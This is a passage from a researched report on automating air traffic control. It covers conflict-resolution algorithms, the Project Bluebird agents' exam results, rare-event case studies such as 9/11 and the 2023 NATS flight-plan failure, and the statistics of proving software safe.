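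His algorithm starts from the time to first loss, which is how long it will be until the aircraft breach the separation minimum. For the crossing pair with the faster northbound aircraft, this is just over five minutes. The program matches the conflict to one of 12 types, 8 of which involve at least one aircraft arriving at an airport. The type determines a list of manoeuvres and which aircraft should make each one, ranked to favour those that cause the least delay. The first option might be a small turn that takes the northbound flight behind the other. A second program then works out the full path, using that aircraft's performance and the forecast winds, and a third checks the path against every other aircraft in the area. If the turn would cause a new conflict, the algorithm moves down the list, perhaps to a climb.

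Erzberger's algorithm handles uncertainty mainly by waiting. Predictions can reach 20 minutes ahead, but too many of the distant ones are false alarms, so the algorithm normally leaves a conflict alone until it is 8 minutes away. The new path must be clear for 12 minutes. If no maneuver on its list works, the algorithm tries again about every two minutes. Between one and two minutes before loss of separation, it makes a last attempt that needs only 5 clear minutes. After that it passes the conflict to a backup called TSAFE, which only turns aircraft away from each other. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* describes a further layer of protection against collisions in the wider plan.

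The planned separation is still only a prediction. The check compares one expected path for each aircraft, and the plan depends on the datalink working and the crew complying.

The algorithm did well against simulated traffic. In an early abstract, Erzberger reported that it could handle the conflicts in Cleveland's en-route airspace at then-current traffic levels and showed promise at up to three times those levels. Kupfer (2007) ran a similar algorithm on 24 hours of Cleveland traffic, at normal and much heavier levels, and concluded that it could resolve conflicts safely and efficiently. By 2010, Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu had extended the approach to sequencing arrivals and avoiding storms (*Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM*). These were computer studies, and the next step was to test the approach with controllers.

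### NASA's control-room simulation

NASA did this over four afternoons in early 2010 and reported the results in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011). Fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors ran eight high-altitude sectors around Kansas City and Indianapolis. Each afternoon was one continuous three-hour session, long enough for shift changes, boredom and fatigue. Storms grew or faded during half of each session.

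Traffic was far above what a controller handles now. The lighter sessions had 2,216 aircraft and the heavier ones 3,060. Sectors averaged between 19 and 29 aircraft, and one with a normal alert limit of 18 peaked at 62.

When the computer found a conflict, it sent a new route to the aircraft by datalink without anyone's approval. It referred a conflict to the controller only if the solution required too much delay or too large a change of path or height. If a conflict was still unsolved two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, TSAFE sent one or both aircraft a new heading. Controllers handled the exceptions, steered flights around storms and made arrivals meet their scheduled times. The simulation assumed that every aircraft had datalink and that its onboard computer sent its planned speeds and weight to the ground, which removes much of the uncertainty in the crossing example.

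The researchers had designed the traffic to produce 1,450 losses of separation if nobody acted, and only 42 happened. That is an impressive reduction, but it still amounts to one loss every 17 minutes across eight sectors, and in 34 of the 42 the aircraft came within 4.5 miles of each other. An air navigation service provider would be very unlikely to accept this. The study also had no comparison run in which controllers worked without the automation, and one would hardly have been possible at those traffic levels.

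Prevot and colleagues replayed all 42 cases, allowing more than one cause for each. In 64%, the system had detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all. At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 33 of the cases. About 24% involved a new conflict that followed a TSAFE turn. Such a turn solves the immediate problem but leaves the aircraft on a heading with no route to its destination until a controller makes one. Controller errors contributed to 12% of cases, and a controller and the computer both trying to solve the same conflict also contributed to 12%.

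The researchers thought that larger buffers could probably prevent most of the milder losses of separation. This is plausible, and trajectory prediction has improved since 2010, but larger buffers require more manoeuvres in airspace that is already full.

Controllers' workload depended more on the storms and the arrival schedule than on the number of aircraft. They described quiet periods as "dull and boring" and the worst ones as "pretty intense". In the session that combined growing storms with heavy arrivals, aircraft spent 325 minutes inside storm cells, about half the 664 minutes they would have spent there without rerouting. The forecast tool projected each storm moving in a straight line at a constant size, so routes that looked clear were often no longer clear a few minutes later. Prevot and colleagues concluded that automated separation could be effective and acceptable "with further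 refinements", while safety "remains an issue". The evidence supports both conclusions, but it comes from a system that still had a controller at every sector.

### Giving a computer the trainees' exam

Carvell and colleagues blame some of the slow progress since then on researchers, who have tended to simplify air traffic control to suit their methods. A program can then do very well at a task that differs from the real job. Carvell's team instead gave programs the exam that human beginners take. The team works on Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. They ran the exam in a simulator that the project had checked against recorded flights.

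The exam comes from Area Basic, a five-month course based on UK regulations that all new en-route trainees at NATS take. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, an invented sector, giving spoken instructions to someone who plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors such as attitude and resilience. The project graded agents on only the first four. Developers could use the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises were hidden from the agents, as they are from trainees.

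Each agent ran three 30-minute simulations while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read the reports together and marked each competency Satisfactory or Unsatisfactory. An agent must be Satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and assessors usually forgive small isolated errors but not a pattern of them.

Because this kind of marking is partly a matter of opinion, the team had at least seven instructors independently grade the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so a single instructor's grade is only a rough measure. The instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

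Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with controllers and from training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another then shortens routes and gets aircraft up to their cruising levels. Falcon, an optimiser, represents each flight as a series of waypoints and heights and adjusts them by evolutionary search, which tries many variations and builds on the better ones. Hawk took the exam again in August, after its developers revised the rules.

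| Competency | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 | Falcon, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Coordination | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The way the agents work explains much of this. Falcon did well on coordination (getting each aircraft out of the sector at the agreed height) because its developers had made that a fixed condition of the search. It did worse on controlling because it searched for highly optimised paths, while instructors wanted orderly, repeatable ones. Hawk's solutions looked more like a controller's, but in January three of its aircraft missed their exit levels. The assessor remarked that Hawk had not tried to have one of them circle to lose height.

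Hawk improved because people read those reports. The developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level. Going from none to three out of four in seven months is quick, but it's less clear how well the improvement would carry over to situations that no report had mentioned.

Computing power was also a constraint. Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, said that one agent failed partly because the team had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could run in real time. He did not name the agent, but he considered its design sound. His comments appear in *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation service providers. Carvell and colleagues give no August grades for Falcon.

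### Why Hawk failed on safety

Hawk did not lose separation in August, but the assessor found one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon's report in January was similar, with no losses but several situations in which safety was not ensured.

An examiner would object in the same way to letting the crossing pair pass at a predicted 5.7 miles, even if both aircraft kept to their expected speeds and never lost separation.

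The six failures to ensure separation are also better evidence than the absence of losses of separation. The three runs total 90 minutes. If losses come at random, an agent with none in that time could still have a true rate of two an hour (the upper end at 95% confidence). The six failures amount to one every 15 minutes, and in each case the aircraft's separation depended only on a forecast.

A machine may not need to meet this standard. NATS teaches ensured separation partly because controllers get busy and forget things, whereas a program can recheck every pair of aircraft every few seconds and correct a bad prediction while there is still time. A machine that could safely rely on predictions might also fit in more traffic. The 62 aircraft in NASA's busiest sector, for example, probably could not all have had ensured separation at once.

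But constant rechecking helps only while the program is running and its messages get through. If the computer or the datalink fails, every aircraft keeps following its last clearance, and there may be no controller who already knows the traffic. An automated sector therefore arguably needs ensured separation more than a human-controlled one does. Ensured separation also looks achievable, since Mallard's 15-minute test checks for something very close to it. But Mallard has not yet been run on the exam, so nobody knows how much delay and extra fuel ensured separation would cause.

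### What the exam left out

Even a full pass would have covered a limited part of the job. Area Basic is only the first stage of a controller's training. The agents also had an easier version of it than people do:

- They sent clearances through a software interface, so they never had to speak, understand a pilot or catch a wrong readback. Whether language models could take over that part is a separate question.
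- The simulator had already fixed the heights at which aircraft would enter and leave, so there was little to negotiate with neighbouring sectors.
- Testers could switch the wind off if an agent could not handle it.
- Medway is fictional, and the traffic was normal. Radio failures, cabin decompressions and aircraft straying into the sector were not part of the test.

Pepper and colleagues write that current agents are already close to controllers' performance in routine scenarios. The August grades support this if it means the standard of a trainee's first simulator exams. They don't show how the agents would perform on a qualified controller's ordinary day. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents in the project, including one trained by reinforcement learning, but the published grades cover only Hawk and Falcon as they stood in 2025. Neither of those used machine learning to choose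 its clearances.

### Since the exam

The newest evidence is from November 2026. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and comment aloud, but the results don't include grades. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account and drew Falcon's plans.

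The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, closing a gap of 5 miles takes 25 minutes. Hawk also kept a flight on assigned headings long after it could have returned to its own route. Hawk had failed its exam for leaving too little margin, but it also left too much in places where a controller saw no danger. These findings are preliminary, and the display invited comments, which will have attracted complaints. Still, they suggest that Hawk is poor at judging which risks matter, and that a wider buffer would not fix this.

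Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine Aerospace America in early 2025 that Bluebird next planned to run shadow trials on live traffic in 2026. An agent would receive the same live information as the controllers at NATS's Swanwick centre, over a link that only carries data out of the operations room. It would direct simulated copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its work with the controllers'. In a rehearsal with recorded traffic, an agent had handled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers worked the airspace above it. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures.

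NATS has announced no results from the live trials. In March, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (NATS, 2026) described prizes the project had won, and in June, *AAWG members stood together* (NATS, 2026) mentioned showing Bluebird to other European providers.

A shadow trial would at least replace Medway with a real sector and real winds. But once the agent gives a clearance that the controller didn't, the simulated aircraft no longer matches the real one, and from then on the trial depends on the simulator's prediction of how the real aircraft would have responded.

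The project's aims are also more modest than the trials might suggest. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) write in *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* that the details of any deployment are still unspecified. They consider two possible uses, an agent that runs a sector while a controller supervises and one that recommends clearances for a controller to accept or reject. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would take "a very long time to regulate", and that the plan after the trials is to step back to more realistic uses in the short and medium term.

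## Rare and unforeseen situations

The exam that Hawk and Falcon took contained only normal traffic. Controllers also handle off-nominal situations, which are departures from normal operations such as emergencies, radio failures and equipment outages. Most kinds are very rare, but there are so many that in a large country one or another is always happening. Engineers call this the long tail, because a graph of how often each kind of situation occurs, ordered from most to least common, would drop steeply and then run on for a long way just above zero.

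People who doubt that computers can replace controllers often give the long tail as their main reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. Unusual situations keep occurring, often enough to matter.
2. Nobody can list them all beforehand.
3. Machines fail in situations that nobody built or trained them for.
4. People cope with those situations.

If all four are true, an automated system will sooner or later get something wrong that a controller would have got right. *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), argues along these lines. It attributes controllers' handling of unexpected events partly to tacit knowledge, skill that comes with practice and is hard to write down. A 2020 NATS blog post asked how a machine could deal with "a new scenario it has never seen before", and added that its answer would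 have to be correct every time. One reader objected that nothing complex is ever 100% correct and that nobody claims as much for controllers or pilots. That seems right, so the argument has to show that machines would handle rare cases worse than people do.

### How often rare events happen

The FAA handles more than 45,000 flights on an average day, and FAA (2026) counted more than 17 million in 2025. An event that occurs on one flight in a million therefore happens about every three weeks.

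That is for one kind of event. If there are $K$ kinds, each with probability $p$ per flight, and $N$ flights a day, the expected number of events per day is $K \times N \times p$. With 1,000 kinds at one in a million each and 45,000 flights a day, the country would have 45 events a day. If each kind were a hundred times rarer, there would still be about one every two days.

The same calculation shows why nobody can list every kind of rare event from past records. If 1,000 kinds of event each happen on one flight in 100 million, then over ten years of American traffic, or about 164 million flights, each kind would occur 1.64 times on average. The chance that a given kind never occurred would be $e^{-1.64}$, or about 19%, so even a perfect record would miss about 190 of the 1,000 kinds. In the following year, around 30 flights would meet one of those. The 1,000 is invented, but any long list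 of very rare events gives a similar pattern.

Some rare events, such as engine and radio failures, are foreseen and have written procedures. A crew that loses its radio follows published rules on route and altitude, so the controller can predict where the aircraft will go, and a programmer can write the same rules into software.

Other situations combine events that designers foresaw only individually. Suppose designers have a good procedure for each of 100 abnormal events. Those events make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three, and the procedure for one event may make another worse. Finally, some situations never occurred to the people who wrote the procedures.

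A bird strike, a fuel leak and smoke in the cockpit have different causes, but the controller responds to each in much the same way, by clearing a path to a runway and alerting the emergency services. For an automated system, choosing the right response matters more than diagnosing the cause, and there may be far fewer responses than causes.

Experience alone can't explain how controllers cope with rare events. In a sector that handles 500 flights a day, an event that affects one flight in a million would occur, on average, no more than once every five and a half years. Most controllers who face such an event are therefore doing so for the first time.

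### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The best example of people coping with something new is the closure of American airspace on 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission staff statement *Improvising a Homeland Defense* lists the assumptions behind the hijacking procedures in place that morning: the pilot would report the hijacking by radio or transponder code, the aircraft would stay easy to identify, there would be time to consult several layers of management, and the hijackers would not be planning to crash. It describes the procedures as "unsuited in every respect" to what happened.

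At 8:13 a controller in Boston Center told American Airlines flight 11 to turn right. The crew acknowledged but never answered again. At 8:21 the aircraft's transponder went off, which removed its identity and height from the radar display. The supervisor told the controller to follow the procedure for an aircraft with no radio. At 8:24 the controller heard a stranger on the frequency telling people not to move, and realized it was a hijacking. Colleagues had already started moving other traffic out of the aircraft's way.

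On September 11, 2001, an aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, and a second one hit it at 9:03. At 9:05, New York Center closed its airspace. At 9:25, a manager at the FAA's command center asked headquarters whether to stop all departures nationwide, and while executives discussed it, the command center gave the order. At 9:42, its staff learned from television news that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

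The shutdown of US airspace on September 11, 2001 was the country's first unplanned one, according to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021). About 4,500 aircraft were flying. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator that day, told the 9/11 Commission that nobody had practised or modelled the scenario. By 12:16 the sky was clear of ordinary traffic, after an average of one landing every two seconds for two and a half hours. The aircraft landed without incident, some of them in Canada, including at Halifax (Kraus, *Looking Back on 9/11*).

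The order was unprecedented, but most of the work that followed was familiar. Controllers routinely divert flights around storms and closed runways, and here they did it for every flight at once. A program that could guide any aircraft to any suitable runway could in principle have carried out the order too, if its designers had allowed for every destination changing in the same minute. The algorithms tested so far assume more orderly traffic. Mallard, for example, needs a fixed route structure.

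Giving the order, however, required someone to realize from a television report that the aircraft still in the air might be weapons. Even if sectors were fully automated, people at the command center would still make that sort of decision. The lesson for designers is only that an automated system must be able to accept instructions they never thought of.

People also made serious mistakes that morning. When American 77 vanished from the display at Indianapolis Center, controllers searched to the west and southwest, but the plane had turned east and flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes. Software contributed, since for the first eight minutes it did not display radar returns that the equipment had received. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that American 11 was still flying, more than half an hour after it had crashed, and fighters took off to look for it. Boston Center asked for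 a nationwide warning to cockpits, but the Commission's staff found no evidence that the command centre told the other centres to send one.

So people coped very well with moving and landing aircraft, which they did every day, and poorly with tracking an aircraft being flown to avoid detection, which they almost never did. This supports a weaker claim than that people cope with unforeseen situations. The attack was also not entirely unforeseen. Tim Roemer, one of the commissioners, pointed out that officials had feared an attack by aircraft on the 1996 Olympics. That possibility never made it into the FAA's procedures.

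### One flight plan in 15 million

The UK's flight planning system failed on a rare case on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British airports. An independent panel reconstructed the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator.

The trigger was a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints (named points along a route), as it normally does. NATS's software then had to extract the part of the route inside UK airspace. It found the entry point and searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were not in it, but the third, Deauville in France, has the code DVL, which was. In the original plan, DVL meant Devil's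 Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from the UK long before its entry.

The software could not interpret a flight plan, so it disconnected itself to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

From then on staff had to type in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800. Controllers could still work because the main computer held four hours of processed plans. But those plans were going out of date, and from 11:00 NATS limited traffic, first to 360 flights an hour and by 13:00 to 30. Each time engineers reconnected the software, a message system sent it the same plan, causing the software to shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did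 not call the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer then found the answer in about 30 minutes.

The failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost somewhere between £75 million and £100 million. It caused no reported safety incidents.

The industry knew about duplicate names, which more than 3,000 waypoints share, and NATS had specified that the software should allow for them. The manufacturer left that logic out when the coding proved harder than expected, and neither company's tests caught the omission. The software had handled 15 million plans without trouble before the failure. The panel listed four conditions that had to coincide, and NATS, in its own investigation, listed six. At American traffic levels, a fault that one plan in 15 million sets off would appear about every eleven months. NATS concluded that "it is not possible to foresee and test for every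 possible scenario". That is true in general, but a weak defence when NATS had already identified this hazard in its specification.

NATS has since fixed the fault. Haigh (2024), in *CAA publication of independent report into NATS technical failure*, told Parliament that the same circumstances were unlikely ever to recur. This gives little reassurance about the many other unlikely circumstances in the long tail.

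The case supports the premise that machines fail in situations they were not designed for. A clerk would have noticed that a flight could not leave British airspace over North Dakota, or would at least have set the plan aside and gone on to the next. The software could do neither, because it was designed not to lose any messages and could not tell one bad plan from a general fault. But clerks are slow. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the busy season and introduce more errors. People did handle the unforeseen situation on 28 August, but at less than a tenth of the normal rate.

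### Aircraft that land themselves

Some aircraft can now handle one rare emergency alone. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) describes Garmin's Autoland, which American and European regulators have certified for several small jets and propeller aircraft. If the pilot passes out, a passenger can press a button. The system can also start by itself, for example after a long period with no input from the pilot. It allows a short delay for anyone to cancel, then does the following:

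- sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code;
- announces its intentions in a synthetic voice, on the radio frequency in use and on the emergency frequency;
- picks an airport within 200 nautical miles, weighing weather, terrain, fuel and runway length;
- usually flies straight and level for 25 seconds, then turns, descends and lands.

IFATCA supports these systems and notes that they have already saved lives. The systems show that a machine can handle a rare situation once somebody has foreseen it. In this case the machine does better than the people on board, who may all be unable to fly.

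For the controller, though, Autoland creates a new abnormal situation. The aircraft chooses its own route and does not take instructions, so the controller has to move other traffic out of its way. No international standard governs what such a system should announce or how it should fly. A Dassault system for cabin pressure loss turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. The Airbus A350's system can instead move the aircraft about 3 nautical miles to the right of its route and descend to 10,000 feet or the lowest safe height. That offset is less than the en-route separation minimum, so traffic lower down on the same route would still be in the way. These systems can also activate when they are not needed. In September 2024 something struck a Cirrus jet on approach to Austin, and according to the pilot the impact set off the landing system. The aircraft's computer recorded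 two activations of ten seconds each, and the pilot landed normally.

European researchers are studying the same problem for airliners with a single pilot. In SOLO, a SESAR project, the German air navigation service provider, DFS, simulated stopping other traffic on the runway once the pilotless aircraft was 25 miles out. The Spanish research centre CRIDA suggested 50 miles. The runway has to be empty because the aircraft may be unable to spot an obstacle on it and go around. At an average of 200 knots, the aircraft would take seven and a half minutes to fly 25 miles and fifteen minutes to fly 50. An airport that lands 40 aircraft an hour would lose 5 to 10 landings.

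The project had not planned for a controller asking the synthetic voice to repeat itself, and its advisers could not settle who is responsible for separation during the landing. Controllers in the simulations stayed well aware of what was happening, but IFATCA calls those simulations unrealistically "perfect" and expects real workloads to be higher. It also doubts that controllers would stay well aware if the emergency surprised them.

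This strengthens the premise that nobody can list every rare situation, because each new safety device adds more. An automated controller would also have to recognise a self-landing aircraft. At present it could rely on little except a transponder code shared with every other emergency and a voice message meant for people. If manufacturers agreed on one procedure, however, it might be easier for a program to plan around such an aircraft than around one flown by a frightened pilot. In SOLO's design, the aircraft keeps to its expected path for seven minutes after an en-route emergency, which would give a human or automated controller time to clear the way.

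### The collision near Washington

The midair collision near Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 counts against the view that people cope well with rare and unforeseen situations. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, in 2026.

One controller in the tower was working two positions that evening, directing both airliners and helicopters. The controller asked the crew of the American Airlines jet, arriving from the south, to land on a different runway, and they agreed to circle to it. An Army helicopter was following the river on a published route that passed close to the new approach path. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet while it was still 6.5 nautical miles away, but poor radio reception kept them from hearing that the jet was circling to another runway.

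It was dark, and several aircraft were approaching from the south. The instructor pilot in the helicopter said that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, under which pilots watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. The controller approved. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the microphone switch for 0.8 seconds as the controller spoke, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported the jet in sight. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

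Each failure was ordinary in itself, as Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) observed. The combination could have been foreseen, because it had already occurred. The Air Current describes an earlier near-collision at the same airport, in which a military helicopter on the river route came within a thousand feet of a regional jet. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind, and the jet's crew abandoned the landing. The NTSB found that several sets of data had shown the risk of a collision and that controllers had raised it repeatedly. It listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to act on such warnings first among the causes.

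People and their procedures can also fail in rare situations, and in this case the adaptability that IFATCA praises was part of the problem. Controllers and pilots had relied on visual separation to keep traffic moving past a badly placed route, and because this nearly always worked, it came to seem normal.

A machine might well have done better in this encounter, because a program that enforced a minimum distance would not have depended on a pilot picking out the right lights. When the NTSB simulated the accident with the airliner version of ACAS X, modified to give commands at lower heights than TCAS does, the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. Even without that change, ACAS X would have alerted the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier. But these results concern warnings and last-moment manoeuvres, and the investigators knew exactly which encounter to simulate. TCAS stops giving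 commands below a certain height, and when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots what that height was, only one knew the limit that applied, according to an NTSB presentation from January 2026.

The collision is also only one accident. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. Going that long without a deadlier one is a remarkable record with around 17 million flights a year, and people deserve most of the credit for keeping those aircraft apart.

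Driverless cars show that a machine can be bad at odd situations and still be much safer than people overall. Robotaxis have had well-known trouble with roadworks and emergency vehicles, which most human drivers handle easily. Yet Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance.

New failures caused by automation are harder to offset in aviation than on the roads. The NATS blog post reported about 27,000 deaths and serious injuries a year on British roads, against about 257 deaths in commercial aviation worldwide in 2019. Removing everyday human error saves many lives on the roads, but air traffic control has much less of that error to remove, so a few new failures in rare cases could cancel the gain.

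### Can machines handle what nobody prepared them for?

Supporters of automation have three main replies to the premise that machines fail on unfamiliar cases.

Some argue that a machine doesn't need to understand a surprise if it has a fallback, a response that is safe whatever has happened. A driverless car can usually pull over. Aircraft have to keep flying, but aviation does use fallbacks, and they have a good record. NATS's software shut itself down in 2023, and nobody was in danger. The order to land all aircraft in 2001 worked even though nobody yet knew how many the hijackers had taken. Autoland is a fallback for a single aircraft.

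People did much of the work in the first two cases, however. If the software that stopped in 20 seconds had been separating aircraft, there would have been no four-hour store of plans to fall back on. The aircraft would have had only the separation that their last clearances ensured. Even if that lasted the 15 minutes that Mallard tests for, something else would then have to take over. It could be a second program written by a separate team, so that the two would be unlikely to share a fault. NATS already uses different software for the main and backup versions of its radio and radar systems, but has found the cost hard to justify for flight plans. The alternative is a person, who would need some way to stay ready.

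A fallback also has to start at the right moment. A simple check caught the route that left Britain before entering it because such a route is impossible, but a wrong answer that looks plausible triggers no check. In 2001, for example, the software at Indianapolis showed controllers a screen without American 77 on it.

Other engineers would rather expose the machine to rare events in simulation, where a one-in-a-million emergency can happen every minute. The evidence for this approach is good for narrow tasks, since engineers refined ACAS X on millions of simulated near misses. Simulation is also well suited to testing combinations of conditions. If testers had generated flight plans in which each of the panel's four conditions was present or absent at random, one plan in 16 would have had all four and stopped the software. With NATS's six conditions, it would have been one in 64. The conditions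 to vary are easier to identify in hindsight, but a tester who started from the known hazard of duplicate names might have found them.

Simulation is less useful for situations that nobody has imagined, because a simulator is limited by what its developers thought to include. It can also misrepresent how people behave, as IFATCA's criticism of the SOLO trials suggests. Deciding how much simulated testing would count as proof is a separate problem.

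General-purpose AI models, like those behind current chatbots and coding assistants, challenge the premise more directly because developers don't build them for a fixed list of situations. They can reason about a case from a description, combining knowledge of geography, engineering and aviation rules. Such a model could plausibly have worked out that the DVL in the original plan was the wrong one. IFATCA's 2025 paper says that AI lacks the nuanced understanding controllers develop, but the research it cites for this dates from 2017, before these models existed.

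Of the three replies, though, this one has the least evidence from aviation. Hawk is a set of rules and Falcon is an optimiser, so their grades don't show how well general-purpose models would do. A model would also need to be right within seconds and nearly every time. A conventional program could check each clearance the model proposed against the separation minimum, much as Erzberger's algorithm checks its own manoeuvres. That would catch a turn into another aircraft, but not a bad choice of airport for a failing aircraft or a misreading of what a hijacker wanted.

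A useful test would add emergencies to an exam like Project Bluebird's, keep them secret from the developers, and have instructors grade the agents and qualified controllers on the same runs. The exam could include only emergencies that an examiner had thought of, but controllers would face the same limit, and the results would at least measure how much better people cope.

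## Proving that an automated controller is safe

An exam of that kind could compare how well programs and people handle emergencies, but it could not show that a program almost never causes a collision. Collisions are so rare that even a bad program would probably finish an exam without one. Before an air navigation service provider lets a program run a sector alone, it needs evidence about failures that may not happen for decades. It must compare that evidence with the target level of safety, which is the highest rate of accidents or dangerous failures that a system may have.

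### Setting the target

Engineers usually start by working out how often a kind of accident has happened. They then decide what rate would be tolerable as traffic grows and divide that rate among the systems that could cause it. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) describes the current American method. Whenever the agency changes its equipment or procedures, a panel identifies the hazards and rates how severe the effects of each could be.

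| Severity | Meaning | Example in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No immediate effect on safety | A crew breaks off a landing, with no danger to anyone |
| Minor | Somebody has to act, but has ample time | Aircraft pass closer than normal but more than 500 feet apart |
| Major | An accident is possible unless somebody acts promptly | Aircraft closing fast pass 100 to 500 feet apart |
| Hazardous | An accident is imminent, or happens without killing anyone | Aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart |
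| Catastrophic | An accident kills at least one person | A fatal mid-air collision |

The panel then estimates how likely each effect is. The FAA derived the boundaries in the next table from ten years of incident and traffic counts, with an allowance for growth. The last column applies to hazards that affect the whole country.

| Likelihood | Expected rate | Nationwide equivalent |
|---|---|---|
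| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | At least once a week |
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Between once a week and once in three months |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Between once in three months and once in three years |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Between once in three years and once in 30 years |
| Extremely improbable | Less than 1 in 1 billion | Less than once in 30 years |

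A hazard that could kill someone is acceptable only in the bottom row. The rate can be per operation (such as a landing), per flight hour, or per hour that a piece of equipment runs, and the FAA warns that these units are not interchangeable. A sector with 20 aircraft accumulates 20 flight hours for every hour its computer runs, so one failure per billion computer hours is one per 20 billion flight hours.

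The FAA puts the average flight at roughly two hours, so 17 million flights a year come to about 34 million flight hours. At one accident per billion flight hours, the country would have one about every 29 years, which agrees with the last column. But the limit applies to each hazard separately, so ten hazards that each just met it would together cause an accident about every three years.

The FAA also considers a risk unacceptable if a single fault could defeat every safeguard and kill someone, however unlikely the fault. The agency's example is a pair of redundant computers that run the same software and so have the same bugs. A shared bug is how NATS lost its flight planning system and the backup within 20 seconds in 2023. Read literally, the FAA's rule would prohibit one program from running a sector, whatever its test record, unless something independent could catch its mistakes.

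Europe used to have a single safety target. In 2001 Eurocontrol set a limit of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours (15.5 per billion), counting accidents to commercial aircraft to which air traffic management directly contributed. This is higher than the FAA's figure, but it covers all hazards together. At American traffic levels it would allow about one accident every two years.

EU Regulation 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, sets no such number. A provider chooses measurable safety criteria for each change and must show that the system will be as safe as it was before, or justify the reduction. This comparison is harder to make for a program that replaces controllers than for a new radar, because the provider first has to know how safe the controllers are.

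### Three billion hours

The most direct way to show that a program meets a target is to run it for a long time and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of $p$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-pn}$. Testers who have seen none can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$ once a program with a rate of exactly $p$ would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

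$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of one in a billion, $n$ is 3 billion hours. One dangerous failure during the test would raise $n$ to about 4.7 billion hours.

A shadow trial in a sector that held 20 aircraft day and night would collect about 175,000 flight hours a year, so it would take some 17,000 years to collect enough. A trial on every flight in the United States would take 88 years. If the target is per hour of computer operation, the single-sector trial would collect only 8,760 hours a year and take about 340,000 years. Europe's old target requires fewer hours, about 190 million flight hours, but collecting them in one sector would still take 1,100 years.

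Two papers published in 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies of it at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if testers start with no opinion about a program and see no failure in $t_0$ hours, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After a million hours without a failure, the chance of a second million is therefore only 50%.

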